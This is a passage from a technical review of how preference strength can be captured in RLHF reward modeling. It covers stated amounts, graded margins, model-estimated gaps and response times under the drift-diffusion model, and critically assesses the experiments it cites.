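That condition is hard to meet, because labelers never actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. If labelers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, it would cancel out, but exaggerating more for health questions than for poems, for example, would matter.

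A labeler may also have no settled value to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation answers often express no genuine preference, and proposes judging how informative an answer is by how consistent the person's attitude is. Whitfill and Slocum do not report the natural test, which is to ask the same labeler for the same amount again a week later. They did compare labelers on a small separate set and found "congruence" of about 67%, but they don't say whether this means agreement on the winner or on the amount. They also paid bonuses for congruence, which gave labelers a reason to guess what others would answer.

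To put the labelers on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. Their uniqueness theorem allows scaling the whole reward function by one factor, but not scaling each group of prompts by a different factor. Since each training example came from one labeler, the division is harmless only under the further assumption that the labelers would have given similarly spread-out values to the same set of improvements. A labeler who happened to receive many important prompts would have those amounts scaled down.

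### Three experiments with stated amounts

The first experiment tests the theorem's central claim. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Labelers chose the better response to each prompt, gave an amount for each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the weight on each model in a mixture of the two. In this setup, DPO favors the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO favors the model with the larger total amount.

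CDPO favored a model the labeler liked at least as well as the alternative in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these, the labeler was indifferent, so both methods counted as right. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result, even in so small a sample. The design is a bigger concern. Labelers who had already assigned an amount to each improvement could choose between models by adding up their own amounts, which would favor CDPO even if the amounts meant little. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, a practice that tends to inflate effects. The 83% also means that counting wins usually gave the right answer.

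In the second experiment, a reward model served as the annotator. DPO received only the sign of the difference between two rewards, while CDPO received its exact size. The researchers used each method to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. CDPO's average gain in true reward was about 50% higher than DPO's, and it scored higher after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. CDPO did much better on pairs with large reward gaps and about as well as DPO on pairs with small ones.

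That advantage is probably a best case. CDPO had perfect measurements of the same quantity that the researchers used for scoring. DPO had labels from an annotator that never erred, so the labels lacked the inconsistency that Bradley–Terry needs to infer the gaps. The result doesn't show how much a noisy human measurement would add.

The third experiment used the amounts in CardinalPrefs and the same training procedure.

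| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

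Overall accuracy was nearly equal, but CDPO gained on pairs with large willingness-to-pay amounts and lost on style, as expected if strength information redirects training toward more important differences. The gain weighted by willingness to pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because CDPO trained on those same amounts. The earlier comparison of prediction errors has the same problem, although the researchers matched the spread of the amounts to that of Bradley–Terry gaps for training, which partly answers the objection about scale. Claude's importance ratings are a more independent check, and on those the gain was 3 points.

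All of these differences are uncertain. The paper gives no standard errors or sample sizes for the table, and the two style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so the style group may have been very small. If accuracy means how often a model ranked the preferred response higher, as the paper's definition suggests, both models were barely better than chance.

The results also depended heavily on β, which is 0.1 in the table. At β = 0.01, CDPO's overall accuracy was 65.0% and DPO's was 50.0%, while at 0.25 both fell to 34.0%. Strength information should mainly change which pairs a model gets right, so a 15-point rise in unweighted accuracy suggests that something else differed. CDPO changes the loss function as well as the labels. Comparing it with a method that used squared error and the same target for every pair would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. As of October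 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues take the opposite view, that a reward model only needs to get the order of responses right, because developers use it to pick out good ones. If a system generates twenty answers to a prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one, the user sees the same answer after any change to the scores that keeps their order.

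The argument doesn't carry over to training that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Cubing these gives 0, 1 and 8, which preserves the order, so picking the highest score gives the same result. But with the penalty weight β at 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the odds of the best response against the middle one by 2.7, and training on the cubed rewards multiplies them by about 1,100. The difference fades as β approaches zero, because the model then gives the best response almost every time under either set of rewards. In practice, a very small β also lets the model exploit errors in the reward model.

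Knowing only which response is better is enough to pick the best model if one feasible model gives the best response to every prompt. It also works fairly well if the gaps between responses are similar in size, since counting wins then gives nearly the same answer as adding up the gaps. Zhao and colleagues suggest making similar gaps more likely by telling annotators to call a tie unless one response is significantly better, though they expect this to work only where a coarse notion of success is adequate. They also argue that the limits of ordinal data have hurt RLHF less in instruction-following and safety training than in reasoning, where useful strategies often lose individual comparisons.

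A small amount of cardinal data may help where order alone isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of cardinal questions grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. These questions could ask annotators to flag especially poor responses or say how large a preference is. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that people often find it easier to call a preference "strong" or "weak" than to put a number on it, and that many preference datasets already contain such answers.

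## Asking annotators for strength, and estimating it with models

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another. Annotators could answer with an amount of money, but they more often choose from a short list of phrases such as "slightly better" and "much better". To train on the answers, developers must then decide what number each phrase stands for and how to use that number in the loss.

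### Turning a grade into a margin

Meta's researchers described one method in *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of openly released language models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The researchers gave each grade a number m, the margin, which was larger for stronger grades. They subtracted it inside the usual loss:

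$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

Suppose an annotator marks A as much better than B, and the reward model currently scores A 1 point higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the gap is 27% of its maximum size. With a margin of 3, the loss is −log σ(1 − 3), or 2.13, and the gradient is 88% of its maximum. A grade of "slightly better", with a margin of 1, would give a loss of 0.69 and a gradient of 50%. The model has the order right in every case, but a stronger grade makes training widen the gap faster.

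However, the loss on a single label keeps falling after the reward gap passes the margin, so a pair marked "slightly better" can still end up with a gap of 10. Soft labels avoid this by recording a preference probability instead of a single winner. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes work by Lee and colleagues that trains on such labels. If a developer decided that "slightly better" meant a 75% chance of preferring A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.10.

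With margins, reward gaps also stop matching choice rates. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators choose A, the rest choose B, and everyone marks the choice "much better". The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at 3.70, which corresponds to a 98% choice rate under Bradley–Terry. The larger gap is fine if the margins are in the right units, but the developer picks the units. A developer who sets margins of 1, 2 and 3, for example, assumes that "better" is twice as strong as "slightly better".

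### Weighting instead of subtracting

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) proposed the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which instead multiplies the plain loss by m, so a "much better" pair counts three times. The table shows how the loss on one pair changes with the chosen response's lead.

| Current lead | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
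| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

Weighting keeps the loss low when the model already has the order right and raises it steeply when the model is badly wrong.

Margins and weights can rank the same responses differently. For example, an annotator might compare 100 pairs in which one response is concise and the other includes a safety warning, and find the concise response slightly better in 75 pairs and the one with the warning much better in 25. The plain loss puts the concise response ahead by 1.10. Margins of 1 for slight preferences and 3 for strong ones increase its lead to 1.71, even though all the strong preferences favor the response with the warning. Weights of 1 and 3 give a tie, since 75 × 1 equals 25 × 3.

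The training loss limits how strongly a single label can push the rewards of two responses apart. A margin brings the push closer to that limit but can't raise it, while a weight of 3 triples the limit. Weighting therefore lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones, which suits a developer who wants to add up utility gaps.

### What the experiments found

The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset has 7,118 pairs of responses. Three to five people graded each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues used several losses to train reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. They also trained a regression model to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators gave each response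 separately, and then tried each loss again starting from that model.

| Training loss | RewardBench score | Score when started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on ratings | 93.0 | – |

Weighting gained about a point over the plain loss in both settings, while the margin gained little or nothing. This ranking is tentative because a score near 92% on this many comparisons has a standard error of about half a point, and because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the language models scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with uncertainty of almost 3 points either way.

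Even if the gain from weighting is real, it may have little to do with preference strength. Wang and colleagues note that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so weighting also reduces the influence of bad labels. RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so its results can't show whether a model got better at estimating the size of the gap between two responses or just learned from cleaner labels.

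Regression did about as well as weighting, and it has the advantage that ratings put responses to different prompts on one scale. But the ratings are coarse. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. Grades and rating differences correlated at 0.90, but annotators rated both responses just before grading the pair, so the two measurements weren't independent.

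The same company's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has over 40,000 preference comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the weighted loss for their standard reward models, relying on the earlier comparison of losses rather than repeating it.

### Margins and noise

Grades might help with a problem that choices alone can't solve, which is telling a small gap with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale q and use the loss

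$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{gap} - m}{q}\right).$$

A larger q leaves the margin where it is but makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap reaches it.

They prove when known margins can determine q. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a margin of 1. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, but its margin is 1 rather than 2. If we knew the value inside σ for each comparison, we could add the first two values and subtract the third, which would cancel the gaps and leave −1/q. If the margin between A and C were 2, the margins would cancel as well and q would remain unknown, so perfectly consistent grades are the least useful for determining q.

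The condition almost never holds in practice. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data meet it. The theorem also assumes the values inside σ are known, but a real dataset gives only a few labels. The researchers therefore estimated q indirectly. They trained five auxiliary models, measured how much each model's gaps differed from the margins on prompts it had not seen, and fitted a small network that predicts q from the prompt. They caution that this q may reflect other errors in the auxiliary models as well as annotation noise.

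They then compared several methods with ordinary DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using an existing reward model to judge responses to 800 prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean that a method did as well as ordinary DPO.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Margins only | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned noise scale | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalization | 56.6% |
| Margins, learned noise scale and length normalization | 65.3% |
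| SimPO, a length-normalized method that ignores strength | 58.9% |

Length normalization divides each response's score by its number of tokens, so that long responses don't dominate. Margins alone gave a modest gain here and almost none with a 1-billion-parameter model, which won 50.6% of the time. SimPO did better than margins alone without using the grades. The large gain appears only when all three changes are combined, and each figure comes from a single training run. We therefore can't attribute much of that gain to stated strength.

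### How reliable a stated grade is

If grades measure preference strength, pairs with stronger grades should be easier to predict, and in Llama 2 they were. The helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time on pairs graded "significantly better", 67.5% on "better", 60.9% on "slightly better" and 54.7% on the weakest grade. Part of this decline could come from the margins, which made training put more emphasis on strong pairs. But the safety reward model, which was trained on far less helpfulness data, showed a similar decline on the same pairs, from 64.6% to 52.2%.

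The instructions determine what the grades measure. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, annotators were supposed to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity and formatting. If everything else was equal, they were supposed to prefer the shorter answer. An annotator who follows these rules reports the developer's view of which differences matter, regardless of how she feels about the pair. That may suit a developer who cares about practical importance, but the scale has a ceiling. A correct answer would get the top grade of 3 whether the other answer had a wrong date in a trivia question or a dangerous dose in a medical one.

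Even with shared guidelines, annotators often disagreed about grades. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.489 for the raw grades. They then kept the three most similar grades for each pair, and dropped pairs where these still differed by more than 2 points or where their average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but much of the increase is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement.

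Grades may also mean different things in different parts of a dataset. In HelpSteer3, grades for general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better" in both directions, while grades for multilingual prompts clustered near zero. HelpSteer3 suggests that the vendor for the non-multilingual prompts may have encouraged stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Neither explanation fits fully, because the same vendor supplied HelpSteer2, whose grades cluster near zero, and the coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. If one group of annotators says "better" where another says "slightly better", a fixed margin will widen the gaps on the first group's prompts for no good reason.

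Khorasani and colleagues audited the HelpSteer3 grades in September 2026. For each pair, they held out one annotator's vote and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all chose the same response. They then averaged the strength of the remaining annotators' grades. When the average was at least 2.5, the held-out annotator agreed with them in all 2,065 cases. When it was 1.5 or less, the held-out annotator agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. The difference is 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32).

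The way NVIDIA filtered the dataset guarantees a result like this. HelpSteer3 keeps the three closest votes for each pair and drops the pair if they span more than 2 points. A vote of −1 can appear beside two votes of 1, but not beside a vote of 2, which is 3 points away. A dissenting vote can survive only if both of the others were "slightly better", so agreement at higher strengths has to be 100%. The audit's totals fit this explanation exactly. Its 2,467 usable pairs gave 7,165 held-out votes, the number expected from 2,349 unanimous pairs with three votes each and 118 split pairs with one each, and 118 is 3.65% of 3,236. Testing whether strong grades predict agreement would require the votes from before filtering.

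Asking the same person again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared two chatbot answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original grade | Chose the same response again | Rate |
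|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between the grades is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. Even if we treat the 75 judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 37 points. The scale also included "about the same", and the paper doesn't explain how it counted repeats that ended in a tie. If it counted them as changes, random answers with the study's usual share of ties (18%) would match only 41% of the time, so 58.6% would be further above chance than a 50% baseline suggests. The test checked only whether the direction of the preference stayed the same, not whether people who said "much better" would say so again.

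With more data (a few thousand repeated judgments), developers could measure how large the margins should be instead of assuming a value. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, two independent judgments match with probability p² + (1−p)². Ignoring ties, the match rates in the table correspond to utility gaps of about 0.9 for "slightly better" and 1.7 for "much better" under Bradley–Terry, which would make the stronger grade worth roughly twice the weaker one.

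### Estimating strength from trained models

Many datasets don't record how strong each preference is, so some researchers estimate it with models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same binary labels from Anthropic's dataset, each in a different random order. For each pair of responses, they calculated the average gap between the two scores and how much that gap varied among the ten models.

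The average gap between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses serves as the estimate of preference strength. The gap was 9.16 for a prompt that asked for a singer's home address, where one response refused and the other gave an address. It was 0.003 when both responses asked what kind of running program the user wanted. For about 25% of the training pairs the gap was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the annotator's label.

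The spread among models is a poor measure of weak preference. It was largest for pairs with very negative or very positive gaps. The refusal had a gap of 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99, while the standard deviation for the running question was 0.22. A developer who discounted pairs with a large spread would discount some of the clearest preferences in the dataset.

The researchers compared the average gaps with GPT-4's choices on a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This is good evidence that the average gap predicts whether a label is correct. But because GPT-4 only picked a response from each pair, without rating how much better it was, the results don't show that a pair with a gap of 8 matters twice as much as one with a gap of 4.

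Training can use the estimated gaps in the same way as stated grades. Wang and colleagues used them as margins, which brought only a minor improvement on the tenth of the data with the largest gaps, where the models already separated the responses well. Soft labels helped more there, because they kept the model from driving the loss to zero by learning superficial patterns. Amini and colleagues' DPO with an offset (ODPO) makes the margin depend on the gap between the two responses' reward scores. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests on 800 prompts, ODPO won 52.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on the larger model and 51.4% on the smaller one, and both confidence intervals include 50%.

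In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) weight preference pairs by a small model's confidence. They train a model with as few as 125 million parameters on part of the human labels, usually 30%, and use it to label the remaining pairs. Each pair then gets a weight of 2(σ(gap) − 0.5), where the gap is the difference between the small model's scores for the two responses. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

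They report that a larger model trained this way outperformed one trained on the full set of human labels. Training on only the small model's most confident 30% of pairs also beat training on human labels. Both results come from single runs, and an existing reward model did the scoring. If the small model and the scoring model both rate answers higher for certain features, selecting confident pairs would raise the score whether or not people liked the answers more. The researchers also call the weight "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but showing calibration would require checking that pairs labeled with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

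### The circularity objection

All of these estimates depend on models trained on binary labels, the same kind of information they are supposed to supplement. If a reward model has wrongly learned the same reward gap for a medical correction as for a better party invitation, it will give both the same margin. Training ten models averages out the effect of training order, but all ten are trained on the same labels and will tend to make the same mistake. A pretrained model also brings information from outside the labels, and may have learned that a wrong dose is dangerous, but the strength estimate then comes from pretraining rather than from the annotator.

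These estimates can still identify noisy labels without new information from annotators. If responses without a factual error win 880 of 1,000 comparisons, the other 120 labels look suspicious. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the pairs with the lowest average gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, but did much better when they reversed the labels on those pairs. Identifying noisy labels therefore helps developers who want to get the order of responses right.

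But cleaning the labels can distort the information they already contain about preference strength. Under Bradley–Terry, the 120 contrary choices keep the estimated value of avoiding an error at 1.99 points. Reversing half of them raises the estimate to 2.75, and reversing all of them makes it infinite. Some of those choices may also come from annotators who saw the error and preferred the response anyway, and a model trained on the majority's choices can't distinguish them from careless clicks.

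## Why quick decisions can signal strong preferences

Response times come from the annotator, so they can contain information about preference strength that a model trained on binary labels can't supply. Psychologists have long known that people take longer to decide when the options are closely matched. In 1967, Moyer and Landauer found that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value. People also take longer to choose between things they like about equally, and the drift-diffusion model offers an explanation.

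### How the drift-diffusion model works

The model treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. In the version that Sawarni and colleagues use for preference learning, a person compares A and B as follows:

1. She reads or looks at the options. This is part of the non-decision time, and the evidence stays at zero until it ends.
2. She starts to weigh the options, and the evidence drifts toward A at a rate of r per second, where r is the utility gap. If B is better, r is negative and the evidence drifts toward B.
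3. Random noise also pushes the evidence in both directions. After t seconds, the noise has typically moved it by about √t.
4. She chooses A if the evidence reaches the decision threshold +a first, and B if it reaches −a first.

Suppose r is 2 and a is 1. In the first hundredth of a second, the drift adds 0.02 while the noise typically moves the evidence by 0.1, so the path looks almost random. Over one second, the drift would add 2 while the noise would typically move the evidence by about 1. The evidence therefore usually ends at the threshold for the better option, and it tends to get there sooner when the gap is larger.

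The model gives exact formulas for the probability of choosing A and for the mean decision time:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

The second formula follows from the first. The evidence ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its average endpoint is a(2P − 1), which equals a·tanh(ar). Since the drift adds r per second and the noise averages to zero, the mean time is the average endpoint divided by r. As r approaches 0, the mean time approaches a².

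The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2ar, so we can't separate the utility gap from the threshold using choices alone, but we can if we also have response times. For example, a cautious person with a threshold of 2 and a utility gap of 1 and a hasty person with a threshold of 1 and a utility gap of 2 both pick the better option 98.2% of the time, but the cautious person takes 1.93 seconds on average and the hasty one 0.48.

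### Where time adds information

The table shows the model's predictions for a threshold of 1. The last column uses Fisher information to compare a choice with a known response time to choices without one.

| Utility gap r | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time (seconds) | Standard deviation of time | Untimed choices that are as informative as one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1 |
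| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 186 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the choice rate rises by less than two percentage points, but the mean decision time falls by almost a third. At gaps this large, the evidence nearly always ends at +a, so the mean time is close to a/r, which keeps falling as the gap grows. Near indifference, when the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, the choice rate rises by 23 points but the mean time falls by only 8%.

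Response times therefore help most where choices are nearly unanimous and binary labels are least informative. Reward estimators built on the model take advantage of this. However, the last column is a best case because it assumes that the model is exactly right and that we know both the threshold and the non-decision time.

### A single time is a noisy measurement

For gaps up to 3, the standard deviations in the table are more than half as large as the means, so a single response time is weak evidence of the gap's size. Nearly 40% of decisions with a gap of 2 are faster than the average decision with a gap of 3. Someone with no preference would decide that fast about one time in six, when noise happens to push the evidence quickly to one side.

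A very slow answer is good evidence against a strong preference, but a fast answer is only moderate evidence for one. An indifferent person takes longer than a second 37% of the time, compared with 7% when the gap is 2 and 0.9% when it is 3.

We can also estimate the gap from a single timed choice. If someone chooses A after t seconds of deliberation, the best-fitting gap is a/t, where a is the decision threshold, with a standard error of 1/√t. With a threshold of 1, a decision in a quarter of a second gives an estimate of 4, plus or minus 2, and a decision in two seconds gives 0.5, plus or minus 0.7. Both estimates are rough but finite, unlike the estimate from a single choice without a time.

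Averaging response times reduces the noise. With 25 decisions at a gap of 2, the standard error of the mean time is about 0.06 seconds, well below the 0.15-second difference between the mean times for gaps of 2 and 3. Without repeated judgments of the same pair, a reward model would have to average over many similar pairs.

### Choosing snacks

In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) tested the model on food choices. Eight Caltech students who hadn't eaten for three hours rated 50 snacks from −2 to 2. They then made 750 choices between pairs of snacks in each of two sessions. The pictures appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students chose by looking left or right. At the end, they had to eat the snack they chose in one randomly selected trial.

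In one session the researchers told the students to answer only once they were sure, and in the other to answer as quickly as possible.

| | Answer when sure | Answer quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the higher-rated snack | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| Mean response time | 574 ms | 426 ms |
| Mean time when ratings differed by 1 | 616 ms | 433 ms |
| Mean time when ratings differed by 4 | 517 ms | 401 ms |
| Estimated threshold | 0.102 | 0.060 |

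Larger differences in ratings led to faster choices, as the model predicts. This is useful evidence because the ratings measured preference strength separately from the choices. The researchers also estimated a separate drift for each rating difference from 1 to 4, and drift increased almost exactly linearly, though four points are a weak test of linearity.

In the unhurried session, raw response times were only 16% shorter for choices between snacks four points apart than for choices between snacks one point apart. Much of the response time was non-decision time, which the researchers estimated at 379 ms on average. Subtracting this leaves 237 ms for the one-point choices and 138 ms for the four-point choices, a drop of 42%. A developer who uses raw times can therefore badly underestimate how much decision time depends on preference strength.

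Differences between people can also hide the relationship between speed and preference strength. The slowest of the eight students took 811 ms on average in the unhurried session and chose the higher-rated snack 97.8% of the time. In the fitted model, this student's drift per rating point was tied for the highest, and the slowness came from a threshold more than twice as high as anyone else's. From speed alone, we would have concluded that this student had the weakest preferences.

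Food choices also provided an early test of whether response times improve predictions. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) cites Clithero (2018), who used the drift-diffusion model to improve predictions of food choices that were not used to fit the model.

### Lotteries, delayed payments and sharing

Konovalov and Krajbich themselves asked whether times alone could reveal preferences. They analyzed experiments on three kinds of choice:

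- **Lotteries.** Participants chose between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble that could lose money. In one version, 61 people made 30 choices each, and in another 39 people made 276 choices each, with every problem appearing twice. There was no time limit.
- **Delayed payments.** Forty-one people chose between $25 now and up to $54 later, with a limit of 3 seconds. Each of 108 problems appeared twice.
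- **Sharing.** Thirty people chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, with a limit of 10 seconds.

The researchers used each person's choices to estimate a preference parameter, such as how much more heavily she weighed losses than gains. They could then calculate how far she was from indifference on each problem. In every experiment, average response times were longest at indifference and fell as the preference for either option grew stronger.

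The most relevant test for reward modeling compares people who made the same choice. All 61 participants in the first lottery experiment were first offered an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 refused. Binary labels would treat these 44 as identical, but those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses over the whole experiment (rank correlation 0.43, p = 0.004). Among the 17 who accepted, a similar correlation of 0.41 was not statistically significant.

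A correlation of 0.43 is impressive for a single response, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Using more problems helped in some cases. The researchers took the problems where most people chose the same option and looked only at the people who chose it. In groups of 19 to 26 people, the median response time on these problems had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.84 with the preference strength estimated from all choices.

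They also tried to recover preferences from response times, without using the choices. Fitting the drift-diffusion model to the times gave estimates that had correlations of 0.36 to 0.57 with the choice-based ones. A cruder method took each person's slowest 10% of decisions, calculated the preference that would have made the person indifferent between the options in each, and averaged the results. Its correlations were higher, at 0.44 to 0.71, which is consistent with slow decisions revealing more about preferences than fast ones.

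People were also more likely to reverse slow choices when they saw the same problem again. In the lottery experiment, the median response time was 2.36 seconds for choices people later reversed and 1.40 seconds for choices they repeated. For delayed payments, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

The relationship held even after the researchers controlled for the estimated gap. The basic model doesn't predict this, because with fixed thresholds and no initial bias, two choices with the same gap are equally likely to favor the better option however long they take. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that a person's actual gap may vary from one occasion to the next. If so, a response time could reflect how she weighed a pair on that occasion, which an estimate based on her other choices would miss.

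All this evidence comes from choices between options that people could take in at a glance, such as two snacks or two sums of money. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that their results may not extend to slower and more complex decisions, since most of the decisions they studied took one to three seconds. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes much longer, and much of that time goes to reading.

### What times reveal without a noise distribution

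The drift-diffusion model makes specific assumptions about noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) ask what we can learn without them. They first show that if the noise can have any distribution with an average of zero, we can't tell from choice rates alone which of two options a person prefers on average.

They illustrate this with a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. Suppose a person's taste for risk varies from day to day, so that she takes the sure payment 60% of the time. On those days she prefers it by at most 0.83 units of utility, but on the other days she may prefer the lottery by as much as 2.31. On average she prefers the lottery by 0.05, even though she usually turns it down. A model that assumes symmetric noise, as Bradley–Terry does, would wrongly infer that she prefers the sure payment on average.

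Response times can solve this problem if decisions are faster when the momentary gap between the options is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not need to know how much faster. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of A choices and B choices made within t seconds. They prove that A has the higher average utility if

$$p\,F_A(t) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

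The condition means that if all the judgments started at the same moment, the running count of choices for A would never fall below the count for B. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 judgments. If A leads or ties at every moment, the data reveal a preference for A whatever the shape of the noise. The condition fails if, say, 25 choices of B and only 10 of A arrive in the first second. B might then be winning less often but by larger amounts, so we can't infer a preference from the theorem.

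With the further assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of two utility gaps is larger. The right statistic is neither the mean nor the median time. If A beats B in 75 of 100 judgments, it is the time of the 25th-fastest choice of A. The reasoning is as follows:

1. B wins 25% of the time, so the momentary gap is below zero in 25% of judgments.
2. Because the noise is symmetric, the momentary gap is more than twice its average in another 25%.
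3. Larger gaps produce faster choices, so these are the 25 fastest choices of A. The slowest of them shows how long the person takes when the gap is exactly twice its average.

If C beats B 95 times out of 100, the statistic is the time of the fifth-fastest choice of C. When this time is shorter than the corresponding time for A against B, the average gap between C and B is larger than the gap between A and B, so the person prefers C to A even if nobody has compared them. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the times can be used to predict exactly how often C would beat A.

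The condition on response times holds in drift-diffusion models with constant or falling thresholds and in random utility models with symmetric noise, including the one behind Bradley–Terry. A researcher who accepts one of these models therefore loses nothing by using the condition to determine which option a person prefers.

But the theorems assume the link between speed and preference strength, so they can't show that it holds for annotators. They also use the whole distribution of response times for each pair, so applying them to reward modeling would require repeated judgments or further assumptions about which pairs are alike.

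### Reasoning backward from speed

Even if strong preferences cause fast decisions, other things can cause them too. Inferring a strong preference from a fast decision is an example of what psychologists call reverse inference, which is safe only when the other causes are rare or measurable.

In the snack experiment, telling students to hurry cut their average response time by 148 ms. In the unhurried session, response times for the weakest and strongest preferences differed by only 99 ms. An instruction unrelated to the snacks therefore affected speed more than preference strength did. It also made choices less accurate, so in the model's terms, the students lowered their thresholds.

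The threshold could also rise when a decision seems important. Suppose an annotator compares two party invitations with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, and then two pieces of medical advice with a gap of 2 and a threshold of 2. Her mean decision time is 0.76 seconds for the invitations and 1.00 seconds for the medical advice. A developer who inferred preference strength from speed alone would wrongly conclude that her preference was stronger for the invitations.

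Konovalov and Krajbich raise a deeper version of the objection. Some psychologists associate fast answers with intuition and slow ones with careful thought. On that view, an annotator who takes a long time may have checked every claim and reached a confident judgment. Under the drift-diffusion model, the same delay suggests that she barely preferred one response to the other. Both can happen, and response time alone doesn't show which did.

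The conclusion also depends on how common strong preferences are. Suppose the threshold is 1 and every pair has a gap of either 0 or 3. If half the pairs have the larger gap, a decision faster than 0.33 seconds comes from a strong preference about 79% of the time. If only a tenth do, that falls to 29%, even though the annotator behaves the same way.

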